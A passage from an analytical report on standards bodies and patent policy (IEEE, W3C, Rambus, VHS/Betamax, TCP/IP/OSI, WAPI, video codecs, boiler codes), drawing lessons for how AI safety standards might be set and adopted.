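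Some details in the FAQ are relevant to AI. Even committees that write only best-practice documents must choose a licensing arrangement, because those documents might describe a patented method. A committee can't change its choice later. It would have to close and a new one would have to form under the new terms, so companies know what they are committing to before they join. People outside a committee can send comments under a separate feedback licence without taking on any other duty to license their patents. This makes it easier for outside critics with patent portfolios, such as universities, to take part.

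### The dispute over IEEE's patent policy

IEEE is an engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi and Ethernet. In 2015 it tightened the promises it asks patent owners to make. An owner who gave the promise had to wait until the courts had finished with the case, including any appeal, before asking for an order to stop an unlicensed company from using the standard. IEEE also recommended that owners base royalties on the smallest saleable part that uses the standard. If that part is a $5 chip in a $500 phone, a 1% royalty is 5 cents when based on the chip and $5 when based on the phone.

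The US Department of Justice decided not to challenge IEEE's updated patent policy, and the legal news site Mondaq quotes the department's view that the update could benefit competition and consumers. Qualcomm, which earns large sums from licensing its patents, objected strongly. Electronic Design's *Qualcomm responds to updated IEEE standards-related patent policy* (2015) quotes the company's complaint that IEEE had used a "one-sided, closed-door process".

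There is some evidence for that complaint. Sidak (2016), in *Testing for Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents*, studied comments on drafts of the policy. Madigan and Mossoff (2018), in *Study Finds IEEE's 2015 Patent Policy Sowing Uncertainty and Slowing Innovation*, report Sidak's finding that the drafting committee consisted almost entirely of companies that pay for patents, and that it rejected opponents' comments at nearly twice the rate of supporters'. The committee's membership is the more worrying finding, because almost all the members were setting rules on prices they would pay themselves. The rejection rate alone is not strong evidence of capture, since any committee that has decided on a change will reject more of the comments opposing it.

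Critics of the policy rely heavily on a 2018 study of IEEE's Wi-Fi and Ethernet work by Kirti Gupta, then an economist at Qualcomm, and Georgios Effraimidis. The study counts letters of assurance, in which patent owners say whether they will license on IEEE's terms. According to Madigan and Mossoff's summary of the results, the number of letters agreeing to those terms fell by 91% after the change. The first two rounds of comments on a draft took 332 days on average, up from 233, and submissions of new standards documents fell by 16%.

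These changes are large, but the study has no comparison group, and Bonani (2023), in *Standard-Setting and the Incentives to Innovate*, criticises it for lacking a proper statistical test. Wi-Fi drafts may have taken longer for reasons unrelated to patents, as many IETF documents did.

The evidence from the letters is harder to dismiss. JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?*, by a critic of the policy, quotes a less friendly letter to IEEE from 2020, in which the Department of Justice said that refusals made up 77% of the Wi-Fi letters in a period starting in January 2016. Many patent owners clearly disliked the new terms. But IEEE went on approving standards even when letters were negative or missing, so a refusal didn't necessarily stop the work. Refusals did leave users of the standard less sure of what they would have to pay, and the letters are meant to reduce that uncertainty.

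IPlytics, a German company that sells patent data, came to the opposite conclusion in reports from 2017 and 2018, which Bonani says found increases in declared essential patents, declarations and new standards documents. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Gupta and Effraimidis argued that an earlier count of submissions included hundreds from standards that used no patented inventions or had little value. When they left these out, an increase became a decrease. Their choice is reasonable for a study of patent owners, but it excludes areas where the policy may have done no harm.

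In 2021 Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang compared the areas of work most exposed to patents with other areas at IEEE and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had moved to royalty-free licensing in 2003. They found little or no measurable decline in participation or innovation at either body, according to Unified Patents' *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect*. Unified Patents, which challenges patents on behalf of companies, supported the study. *New study does patent monetization promote SSO participation* (2021), from the app developers' trade association ACT, quotes their conclusion that any link is "much weaker than purely theoretical arguments to the contrary often suggest".

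The study's failure to find a decline doesn't show that there wasn't one, especially since a broad group of patents can hide changes in the few that matter. Still, the study is better evidence than a before-and-after count of letters because it used several measures and comparison groups.

Michela Bonani's work is less closely tied to either side, but its conclusions have shifted between versions. The May 2023 draft compares firms that had declared essential patents to IEEE with similar firms that had not, and finds that the policy cut standard-related patenting among affected firms by 40.4%. Their research spending and total patent filings did not change measurably, so Bonani suggests that they moved their efforts to standards written by other organisations. Firms with the largest patent portfolios, which usually make products as well, filed more standard-related patents after the change.

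The published version, *Standard-setting and the incentives to innovate* (2026), which was supported by a European Research Council grant, is more favourable to the policy. Owners of essential patents did file fewer patents, but the increase in filings by other firms was larger.

This result casts doubt on the 40.4% figure, because the firms that filed more are the kind the 2023 draft used as its comparison group. Suppose each group files 100 patents a year, and the policy lowers the owners' filings to 80 and raises the other firms' to 120. A researcher who assumes the policy didn't affect the other firms will conclude that it cut the owners' patenting by a third, when it actually cut it by a fifth.

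Together, the studies suggest that the policy moved innovation from one set of firms to another more than it reduced the total. The OASIS results are similar in that respect. But patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a firm can file fewer patents and still bring good ideas to a committee.

Starting in January 2023, IEEE relaxed the court-order rule and the chip-price rule. If the 2015 terms drove patent owners away, some should have come back, and other firms' gains should have shrunk. A study of the years since 2023 could check this and would probably be more useful than another analysis of 2015.

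### Picking good technologies or making them successful

A standards body can seem influential merely because it endorses technologies that would have succeeded anyway. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* (2008), Marc Rysman and Timothy Simcoe tried to separate this selection effect from the body's own influence. They looked at US patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies, and measured each patent's importance by how often later patents cited it.

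In *Patents and SSO Performance*, Rysman and Simcoe report that patents disclosed to standards bodies got many more citations than others from the same field and year. Much of this gap probably arose because the disclosed patents would have been cited more anyway. To look for an effect of the standards body itself, they compared citations to a patent before and after its owner disclosed it, and found that citations rose. If disclosure caused the rise, the standards bodies were responsible for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap.

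The main weakness of the citation evidence is that a company may disclose a patent just as its technology is taking off, when citations would have risen anyway. Standards bodies also don't choose technologies purely on merit. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) point out that members may lobby to get their own technologies into a standard. Finally, a citation shows that a later inventor or patent examiner thought a patent relevant, but not that anyone uses the standard.

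Even so, the study gives some reason to think that endorsement itself has an effect. The disputes at the IETF also suggest this, since companies would hardly argue for months over a label that made no difference.

### Applying the results to AI safety standards

Almost all of this evidence concerns compatibility standards in communications and the web. Simcoe considers this an advantage for studying delay, because nobody has to police a compatibility standard once it exists. Simcoe expects similar conflicts over certification programmes and codes of conduct, but thinks they may show up in other ways, such as poor compliance, forum shopping or competing standards.

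A quick agreement on an AI safety standard could therefore be a bad sign, because companies that don't intend to change much have little reason to argue about the text. At the IETF, a long dispute at least meant that participants expected the result to matter. Anyone judging an AI standards committee by its speed would also need to know what its members did afterwards.

The licensing results probably apply better to shared technical protocols than to management standards. A protocol for AI agents could easily involve valuable patents, and a royalty-free rule might then deter some of the companies that own them. Most participants developing a standard for risk assessments or record-keeping have few royalties to lose, so a royalty-free rule is less likely to drive them away. The studies don't test the effects of other charges that could matter for AI safety, such as the price of a standard's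 text or of access to a restricted test set.

Choice of forum is likely to be a bigger problem for research on AI standards than it was for research on the IETF. A large AI developer can work through ISO, join a consortium or write its own safety framework. If researchers find that companies following one standard have fewer accidents than those following another, the reason may be that careful companies preferred the first standard.

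Researchers could get better evidence from an AI committee that publishes both standards and purely informative reports. If the committee opened its archives, they could make a comparison like Simcoe's. A standards body could also test a new voting or licensing rule by introducing it first in committees chosen by lottery. The lottery would address the problem that bodies usually change their rules in response to trouble.

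Sample size would still be an obstacle. Simcoe's main estimate of 7.8 days is based on 1,166 documents and has a standard error (a measure of its likely random error) of 1.9 days. By NIST's count, the main international AI committee had published 28 documents by June 2024. With a sample that small and everything else equal, the standard error would be about 12 days, larger than the estimated effect. Including the 33 projects then in progress would only reduce it to about 8 days, so a study of AI standards would have to pool the records of several committees to detect an effect the size of the IETF's.

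## Case studies of standards wars and patent disputes

Statistics on standards bodies rarely show why a particular company chose one standard over another. Histories of individual disputes provide better evidence, because contracts, trade papers and court files record what companies offered one another and when. But several explanations usually fit the same events, so the most useful details are those that fit one explanation and contradict another.

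### VHS against Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in Japan in April 1975. JVC, a much smaller competitor, followed with VHS in October 1976, and neither machine could play the other's tapes. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives production figures for all manufacturers of each format.

| Year | Betamax machines | VHS machines | Betamax share |
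|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1981 | 3.0 million | 6.5 million | 32% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% |

Sony wanted other companies to license Betamax, contrary to the popular story that it kept the format to itself while JVC licensed VHS to everyone. By February 1977 it had signed up Toshiba, Sanyo and the American company Zenith. But Sony was a difficult partner. It had started preparing its factory before it showed the design to JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, so any change they asked for would have been expensive. In July 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence. Sony was also reluctant to make machines for other companies to sell under their own names, an arrangement Hitachi needed until it could build its own.

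JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi with finished recorders, helped its partners with manufacturing and let them work on the design, which gave them much more than a patent licence alone would have. Patents were not the main obstacle, since Sony, JVC and Matsushita had agreed in 1970 to license their video-recording patents to one another.

A rival explanation is that buyers wanted longer recording times. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Sony caught up within five months, but in February 1977 the American television maker RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and had a four-hour version in two months. Sony didn't pass four hours until March 1979, and VHS overtook Betamax in the meantime.

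Cusumano and colleagues treat differences in features as short-lived and credit VHS's success mostly to JVC's alliances. But a year-and-a-half gap in features seems important when it came just as the lead changed hands. The effects of features and alliances are also hard to separate, because Matsushita developed the four-hour machine to win RCA as a partner. Matsushita had also invested heavily in factories. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group.

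Film rental is a weaker explanation for why VHS overtook Betamax. In the late 1970s, VHS was already ahead, though three-quarters of American VCR owners had bought no recorded tapes. Rental shops hastened the end of Betamax in the 1980s by stocking the format that most customers owned. But the early lead of VHS may not have decided the outcome. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market and found no point at which a format's lead became irreversible.

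Japan's industry ministry tried to stop the contest in the summer of 1976. It suggested that JVC adopt Betamax, which was already on sale, or negotiate a common design with Sony. Neither happened, and the ministry set no penalty for refusing.

### TCP/IP against OSI

From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, two groups of engineers competed to write the rules computer networks use to exchange data. One group worked through ISO on a family of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The other, funded by the US Defense Department, developed TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

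OSI had far more official support than TCP/IP, but TCP/IP had won by the mid-1990s. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, lists IBM, other large computer makers and governments on three continents among OSI's backers. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that followed OSI, starting in August 1990.

One explanation is the way OSI's committees worked. Anyone with an interest could take part, and hundreds of engineers did. Telephone companies wanted a network that reserved a path for each exchange, as in a phone call, while many computer scientists wanted to send each packet of data separately. The committees included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. According to a member of the American delegation, IBM's representatives also skilfully exploited quarrels among the others to protect their company's business.

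The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) gives the winners' view, contrasting OSI's slow procedures and partly unfinished standards with the internet engineers' habit of testing prototype code as they went. Russell's account is less flattering to the winners, who had a small community and a generous sponsor. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes a summary of Russell's later book that goes further, saying that OSI was in some ways the more open project and that the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department.

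Price offers another explanation. Companies that made OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time, whereas anyone could implement TCP/IP for free. An engineer at IBM France told Russell that TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it", which describes software more than documents. A computer company would spend far less on copies of a standard than on wages for the programmers who turned it into a product, and free working code saved it those wages too.

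Two government orders support this reading. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, and contractors who wanted to stay connected had to adopt TCP/IP. They could do so because the department had funded researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. A large buyer also backed the 1988 order in favour of OSI, but OSI products were late and expensive, and a cheaper network already worked. A purchasing rule for AI safety standards could fail in the same way if agencies must demand conformity before test tools and trained assessors exist.

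A standard with free documents and open discussion can still spread slowly. The internet's engineers defined IPv6 in 1996 to replace their own addressing system, but it carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013 because most networks still worked well enough with the old version.

### WAPI against Wi-Fi

China tried to replace the security system in Wi-Fi because attackers could easily break WEP, the original encryption method, which discouraged businesses and government offices from using wireless networks. In 2001, the Chinese government formed a group of research institutes and manufacturers to write an alternative, and it published the result as a national standard in May 2003 (Gao, 2008, *WAPI*).

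In November 2003 the Chinese government announced that from 1 December nobody in China could make, import or sell wireless networking products that did not comply with WAPI, China's security standard for wireless networks. It treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave access to only eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign manufacturers had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, which might be a competitor and could set a high fee. They also feared that it would learn their designs.

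After protests, the Chinese government gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply with the WAPI requirement. Intel said in April that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. American officials took up the dispute as a trade matter, and on 21 April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some export restrictions.

American pressure mattered, but WAPI also lacked usable products. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had obtained certification that April, and two ministry officials told Gao that its network equipment was too expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi. If the ban had taken effect, Chinese buyers would have had almost no replacements for the foreign products.

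China then asked ISO and the IEC to make WAPI an international standard, in competition with IEEE's improved security method for Wi-Fi. In March 2006, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, and 24 of 31 voted for the IEEE method. Some members objected that WAPI's development had been relatively closed and that they couldn't rule out a backdoor into encrypted messages. Others worried that WAPI wouldn't work with existing equipment. China complained about the process, with some reason. The United States had refused visas to three of China's five delegates for an earlier meeting, and IEEE lobbied hard during the vote.

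According to the Linux kernel's documentation, the algorithm was released in January 2006, which gave other countries only two months to study it before the ballot closed. China resubmitted WAPI in October 2009, and in January 2010 a majority voted in favour, with the United States and Britain the main opponents. Publishing the algorithm may have won over some countries, but their reasons could also have changed in the four years between the votes.

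Chinese regulators spread WAPI more effectively when they began to approve phones with wireless networking only if the phones supported it. The trade magazine CIO reported that Apple had built WAPI into a new iPhone, after earlier removing Wi-Fi from the iPhones it sold in China. A state that controls a large market can therefore impose a standard once foreign companies are able to implement it. But a phone that supports WAPI can still connect by ordinary Wi-Fi, so counting such phones doesn't show how many people use WAPI's security method.

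Part of the objection to WAPI was that competitors held its secrets. AI test questions often have to stay secret too, but an independent laboratory would avoid the worst of this problem if it kept the questions and let outside experts inspect them in confidence.

### Why famous wars mislead

People remember VHS because it won. Cusumano and colleagues count six incompatible home-video formats in development in 1974, but most have disappeared from popular accounts. Philips later introduced another, the V-2000, which had good technical features but was expensive and late. It still had about a fifth of West German sales in 1983. A study of West Germany alone that year would have found three surviving formats and no decisive winner.

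Studying only successful standards can make a common feature look like the cause of success. For example, if 80 of 100 standards have open licensing, and 8 of those 80 succeed along with 2 of the other 20, the success rate is 10% in both groups. But in a history of only the ten successful standards, eight would have open licensing.

Case histories also leave out companies that avoided a contest. The makers of compact-disc players agreed on one format, so there was no standards war to document. Standards that nobody adopted are even harder to find, because they leave few court cases to study and few customers or retired engineers to interview. They are probably the more relevant comparison for AI safety standards, since a developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its product without adopting a rival one.

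These case histories can still disprove general claims. WAPI shows that a powerful state's backing is not always enough, and IPv6 shows the same about free access to a standard's text. The histories can't establish how often either one helps.

### Rambus and undisclosed patents

Patent disputes have a different selection problem. Companies usually sue over a standard only after it has become valuable, so court records mostly cover successful standards.

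Rambus designs computer memory and licenses its inventions to chip manufacturers. Its founders applied for a patent in April 1990, and in February 1992 the company joined JEDEC, the body that sets standards for memory chips. JEDEC approved one standard in May 1993. Rambus left in June 1996, and JEDEC approved a faster successor to the standard, DDR, in 1999. Starting that year, Rambus told manufacturers that chips made to either standard infringed its patents.

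The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused Rambus of hiding its patent plans from other members of a standards committee. In a court filing, the FTC said Rambus had also used what it learned at the committee's meetings to amend its pending patent applications. Under American law, an amended claim can keep the original filing date if the first application already described the invention. A company can therefore amend a claim after a meeting to cover the technology the committee chose, and the claim can still be dated before that choice.

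An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2004, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2006. The following year they limited Rambus's royalties to 0.25% for chips made to the first standard and 0.5% for DDR, with no royalties allowed after three years.

In April 2008 an appeals court set aside the FTC commissioners' decision. Its judgment (available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's online collection) depended on what JEDEC would have done if Rambus had been open. If JEDEC would have chosen another technology, Rambus's silence shut out a competitor and could be unlawful monopolisation. If it would have chosen Rambus's technology anyway and asked for a promise of reasonable royalties, the silence only let Rambus charge more, which the court said was not monopolisation by itself. The FTC had found that one of these would have happened but had not proved which.

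The court also seriously doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules, which even the FTC had called "not a model of clarity". Members thought they had to disclose patents and applications relevant to the work, but it was much less certain that they had to disclose planned amendments.

*Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on the standards website ConsortiumInfo, calls the court's reasoning that high royalties would attract competing technologies a startling misunderstanding. The objection seems right. High prices attract competitors in most markets, but a manufacturer that switched to a different memory design would no longer be making chips that fit the standard.

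The European case ended in a compromise in December 2009, when the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) announced legally binding limits on Rambus's royalties. Rambus (2009) reported that it would charge at most 1.5% for several newer kinds of memory chip and nothing for the two older ones, under five-year licences. The Commission did not fine Rambus or find that it had broken the law.

The standards spread despite the patents and lawsuits. By the time of the American ruling, 90% of memory chips of this type followed them. The patents affected who paid whom, and both sides spent years on the lawsuits, but manufacturers kept making the chips. The Rambus case is therefore good evidence that hold-up can happen, but not that patents prevent adoption.

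Stricter disclosure rules, though an apparent remedy, would burden large companies more than small ones. *Intellectual Property Rights and Standard Setting* (Updegrove, 2007) describes a 1996 settlement in which the computer maker Dell agreed to license a patent without payment because it had not disclosed it to a standards body. Dell said its representative hadn't known about the patent. The settlement alarmed large companies, since some belonged to hundreds of standards bodies and could not afford to search all their patents for each body. Small companies had few patents to search and worried more that another patent holder would charge them later.

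### The web's royalty-free policy

The W3C, which writes many of the web's technical standards, avoided much of this problem by adopting a royalty-free patent policy. In August 2001 it proposed letting patent holders charge royalties on some of its standards under reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. It dropped the idea after many programmers protested, and approved the royalty-free policy in May 2003.

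Under this policy, a company that joins a working group promises a free licence to any of its patents that the finished standard requires. It can exclude a patent by naming it before a deadline, which is 150 days for the first public draft. If the company misses the deadline, even because it never searched its files, it can't charge users of the standard for that patent.

Part of the programmers' objection was practical. Updegrove explains that some open-source licences, which let anyone copy and change a program, bar distributors from adding certain patent terms. A royalty on each copy is also hard to collect when nobody counts the copies. Browser makers were giving their products away, so they had no sales revenue to cover even a small royalty.

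The policy binds only those who take part, and no policy on members' patents can prevent lawsuits by companies outside the consortium. In August 2003 an American jury ordered Microsoft to pay about $521 million to Eolas, a small non-member that claimed a patent on running interactive programs inside web pages. Microsoft settled in 2007, and another jury found the patent claims invalid in 2012.

The web already had hundreds of millions of users before the royalty-free licensing policy of 2003, so the policy can't have caused that growth. Most companies had not been charging for essential patents, and the policy turned this habit into a commitment. Simcoe and Zhang found that participation barely changed afterwards, which fits this explanation, since companies gave up income that few of them had been collecting.

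### Video compression and competing patent pools

Video standards are a closer comparison because similar products have had different licensing arrangements. H.264 had one main patent pool, which charged manufacturers up to $0.20 per device, with an annual limit. H.264 became the usual format for online video and spread to almost every phone, computer and television.

Its successor, HEVC, appeared in 2013 and needed roughly half the data for the same picture quality. The first pool again asked for $0.20 a device. In 2015 a second pool announced its own prices, initially up to $1.50 for an ultra-high-definition television, plus 0.5% of some revenue from video services. A third followed in 2017 without publishing its prices. Some patent owners joined no pool, so paying all three would still not have covered every patent.

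A television maker therefore faced charges of $1.70 from the first two pools, more than eight times the H.264 charge, and an unknown amount from other patent owners. These separate charges are the royalty stacking that the economic models predict. The uncertainty may have mattered as much as the price, because a company can pass on a known cost to its customers but can't easily set a price when another patent owner might send a bill next year.

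In September 2015, Amazon, Cisco, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix formed the Alliance for Open Media to develop AV1, a royalty-free alternative to HEVC. They released it in March 2018. Members license their essential patents without payment, and a company that sues over AV1 can lose its own licence. Two weeks before the release, the second HEVC patent pool dropped its charges for streamed video. The timing suggests that AV1 helped HEVC's users too, although the pool had been under pressure for years.

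Royalties did not prevent the adoption of HEVC. Apple has used it on iPhones since 2017, and ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs depend on it. But Google's Chrome browser had no general support for it until 2022. AV1 also took time to spread despite being free, partly because phones need suitable chips to play it without draining the battery. Apple first included such a chip in an iPhone in 2023. Netflix reported in December 2025 that AV1 carried about 30% of its streaming, but Netflix is not a typical adopter, because it helped found the alliance and saves money on every stream that uses less data.

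The Alliance for Open Media, which developed the AV1 video format, could waive royalties only on its members' patents. In March 2019 the licensing company Sisvel announced a pool of patents that it considered essential to AV1 and asked for €0.32 per device with a screen and €0.11 per device without one. At those rates, a company selling ten million televisions a year would owe €3.2 million annually to use a standard that its developers call royalty-free. Including a patent in a pool doesn't prove that it is valid or essential, but a manufacturer still has to pay for a license, challenge the patent claims or risk being sued.

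The contrast with H.264 suggests that fragmented licensing hurt HEVC more than royalties themselves did. HEVC's timing was also worse, because by 2015 a few very large video companies had enough engineers and money to build their own alternative, which most groups of standards users could not have done.

### Mobile telephony

Mobile phones are the strongest evidence that a standard can be widely adopted despite royalties. Thousands of patents cover the main network standards, the owners charge for them under FRAND promises, and the world now has more mobile subscriptions than people.

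The royalties that three patent owners seek on a 5G phone can total more than $20. Qualcomm's published terms for phones that use 5G and older networks set a royalty of 3.25% on up to $400 of the phone's price, for a maximum of $13. Ericsson has asked for up to $5 per 5G phone and Nokia for up to €3. Large manufacturers negotiate, however, and often trade patents instead of paying the full price.

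People pay because a phone that works on the network is worth far more to them than the royalty. The patent owners also have a reason to keep improving the standard, since they earn money when others use it. Even with near-universal adoption, the fees may do harm by keeping small manufacturers out or by making phones more expensive without reducing sales much.

The arrangement has caused more trouble in the car industry. *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026) examines Avanci, a pool that licenses mobile-network patents to that industry. Avanci licensed carmakers but not the suppliers of the components that connect the cars. One supplier, Continental, sued in the United States and lost, partly because it could still get the technology through the carmakers. Kasap argues that royalties should depend on how much a product uses its connection,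 because some AI products need one constantly and others hardly at all. This would be fairer than a flat charge per car, but it would require collecting usage data, and the industry has long counted units sold.

An AI system can work without following a safety standard, so a fee that phone makers would treat as an ordinary cost of entering the market could give an AI developer another reason not to adopt the standard.

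### Patents on AI safety methods

Patent offices around the world granted 3,833 AI-related patents in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023, according to Kasap, a Turkish lawyer who did the research for the Japan Patent Office in 2025 and early 2026. Kasap also looked for patents and applications that address safety, and found examples in Japan, Europe and the United States for self-driving vehicles and AI medical devices, and for general aims such as accuracy, robustness, reducing bias and human oversight. Kasap considers their range adequate to deal with the new risks. That assessment is too generous, because a patent shows that an examiner found an invention new, but is little evidence that it makes a system safer.

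Some methods that an AI safety standard might call for are already patented. The American company Digimarc has been patenting ways to hide marks in images and other media since the 1990s, well before labeling AI-generated images became a concern. The security company HiddenLayer holds patents on monitoring machine-learning models for attacks.

Other developers have given their methods away. In October 2024 Google released the code of SynthID Text, which marks AI-written text by slightly changing the model's choice of words, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence covers the contributors' patents on the code they supplied, but it may not protect a company that writes its own program for the same method. Inspect, the British government's software for evaluating AI models, uses the MIT licence, which has no patent clause. A standards committee should therefore ask about patents even when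 it refers to free software.

There is little evidence that patents have blocked an AI safety standard so far. No public dispute over such a standard resembles the Rambus case, and the people Kasap interviewed did not expect essential patents to become as common as in telecommunications. They argued persuasively that most AI standards specify what a developer must achieve and allow several ways of doing it, whereas a phone has to send its signal in exactly the way the network requires. A company that can't license one method of testing for bias can use another. The interviewees also said that owners of AI patents rarely enforced them aggressively, except where companies compete directly over physical products such as cars and medical devices.

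The risk would be higher for a standard that required one exact method. Watermarks are the most likely example. If every company used its own, a detector would have to recognise them all, so a committee might choose a single design. A patent on that design would be essential to the standard. A protocol that AI agents use to identify themselves raises the same problem.

Kasap proposes a patent pool called Building Trustworthy AI to help small companies comply with AI standards. It would collect useful but non-essential patents and offer them in packages, so a start-up could license several safety methods in one contract. American competition authorities have approved a similar programme for university patents on self-driving vehicles and other technologies.

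Kasap acknowledges that the proposed pool could reduce competition. A pool lowers prices when users need all the patents in it. But if two patents cover interchangeable methods, their owners would normally have to undercut each other, and a pool that licensed both could end that competition. The availability of alternative methods, which makes essential patents unlikely, therefore also makes a pool riskier. Kasap suggests that independent experts check that the patents complement one another, and that owners remain free to license them outside the pool. With those safeguards, the pool might save small firms some legal work. It is less clear that they need this help, since the study finds no severe threat from patents to AI innovation at present and describes the main burden on small firms as the cost of meeting thousands of technical specifications.

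The absence of disputes over AI safety standards is only weak reassurance, because the standards are young and few companies yet earn money by following them. Rambus made its claims six years after JEDEC approved the first standard. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so a similar delay would last until the end of 2029. Committees will probably get royalty-free promises more easily before then than after.

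## Case studies of safety and security standards

A factory owner who buys a stronger boiler pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to workers and neighbours. This is the safety-standard game from the economic models, in which a company does better by not adopting the standard, whatever its rivals do. Standards for boilers, wiring and encryption are therefore closer precedents for AI safety standards than those for video formats or phone networks.

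### Boilers, state laws and insurers

In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The factory was using it during maintenance on its newer boiler, and it shot up through three floors and the roof, according to *Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Boilers had been exploding throughout the previous century, but no American state had a legal code for them.

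Better inspections might not have prevented the disaster. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance company, who blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". Overlapping riveted plates could hide cracks, and the later national code required a different kind of lengthwise joint in larger boilers.

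Massachusetts appointed a board to write boiler rules, and its first set was three pages long. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", but ASME helped overcome their objections and the state passed a law in 1907. Other states then wrote their own rules, so a manufacturer that sold across the country had to satisfy each of them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes someone who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it.

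ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915. In 1919 state inspectors founded a national board so that one inspector's approval would count everywhere. By 1982, 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the code.

State boiler laws discouraged manufacturers from ignoring safety, and differences between the laws gave them a reason to want a single standard. A boiler that met the common code could be sold almost anywhere, an advantage that normally comes from compatibility standards. Conflicting state laws on AI could have the same effect on developers, though developers might also push for a weak national standard that overrides the strictest state laws.

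Insurers made it harder to adopt the boiler code without following it. They employed inspectors, many states accepted those inspectors' reports, and an insurer that let a bad boiler pass might have to pay for the explosion. Inspectors could also test a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level, and a weak one would leak or burst without hurting anybody. AI evaluators have no test that predicts accidents so directly.

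Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. The code probably contributed, but factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors, and manufacturers learned to weld boilers instead of riveting them.

### An official interpretation used against a competitor

The boiler code's success meant that anyone who could influence its interpretation stood to gain. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

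John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin as chairman. He wrote the reply and treated it as "unofficial" to avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's stationery.

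According to the reply, a device with a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above the danger level. That was wrong, because a manufacturer can mount the device higher. For example, if the water falls by 1 centimetre a minute and the device waits two minutes, a device mounted 3 centimetres above the danger level cuts off the fuel with 1 centimetre to spare. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

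Hydrolevel complained in March 1972, and ASME replied in June that the code did not forbid time delays. But the reply also confirmed the intent of the first letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel's sales continued to suffer. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. James's part in drafting the letter came out only in 1975, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

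The Supreme Court ruled for Hydrolevel by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun (1982), in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, held that ASME was liable under competition law because Hardin and James had appeared to act with its authority, even though they were helping their own side and not ASME. Blackmun reasoned that a standards body liable only for conduct it had approved would have a motive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

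ASME then changed its procedures. It required at least five people, instead of two, to review an interpretation before release. It also began publishing its interpretations, told recipients that they could appeal, and made volunteers sign a conflict-of-interest statement. Publishing the interpretations was probably the most useful change, because Hydrolevel had learned of the 1971 letter only months later, from a former customer.

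AI standards offer many similar opportunities. A phrase such as "appropriate testing" is open to many interpretations, and the people with enough expertise to interpret it often work for AI developers. Rules for voting on a standard's text do not protect against their influence over how it is later interpreted.

### A packed vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt into law. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run wires through steel conduit, and a maker of plastic conduit asked NFPA to allow its product too. One of NFPA's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members attending the annual meeting.

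Steel companies recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

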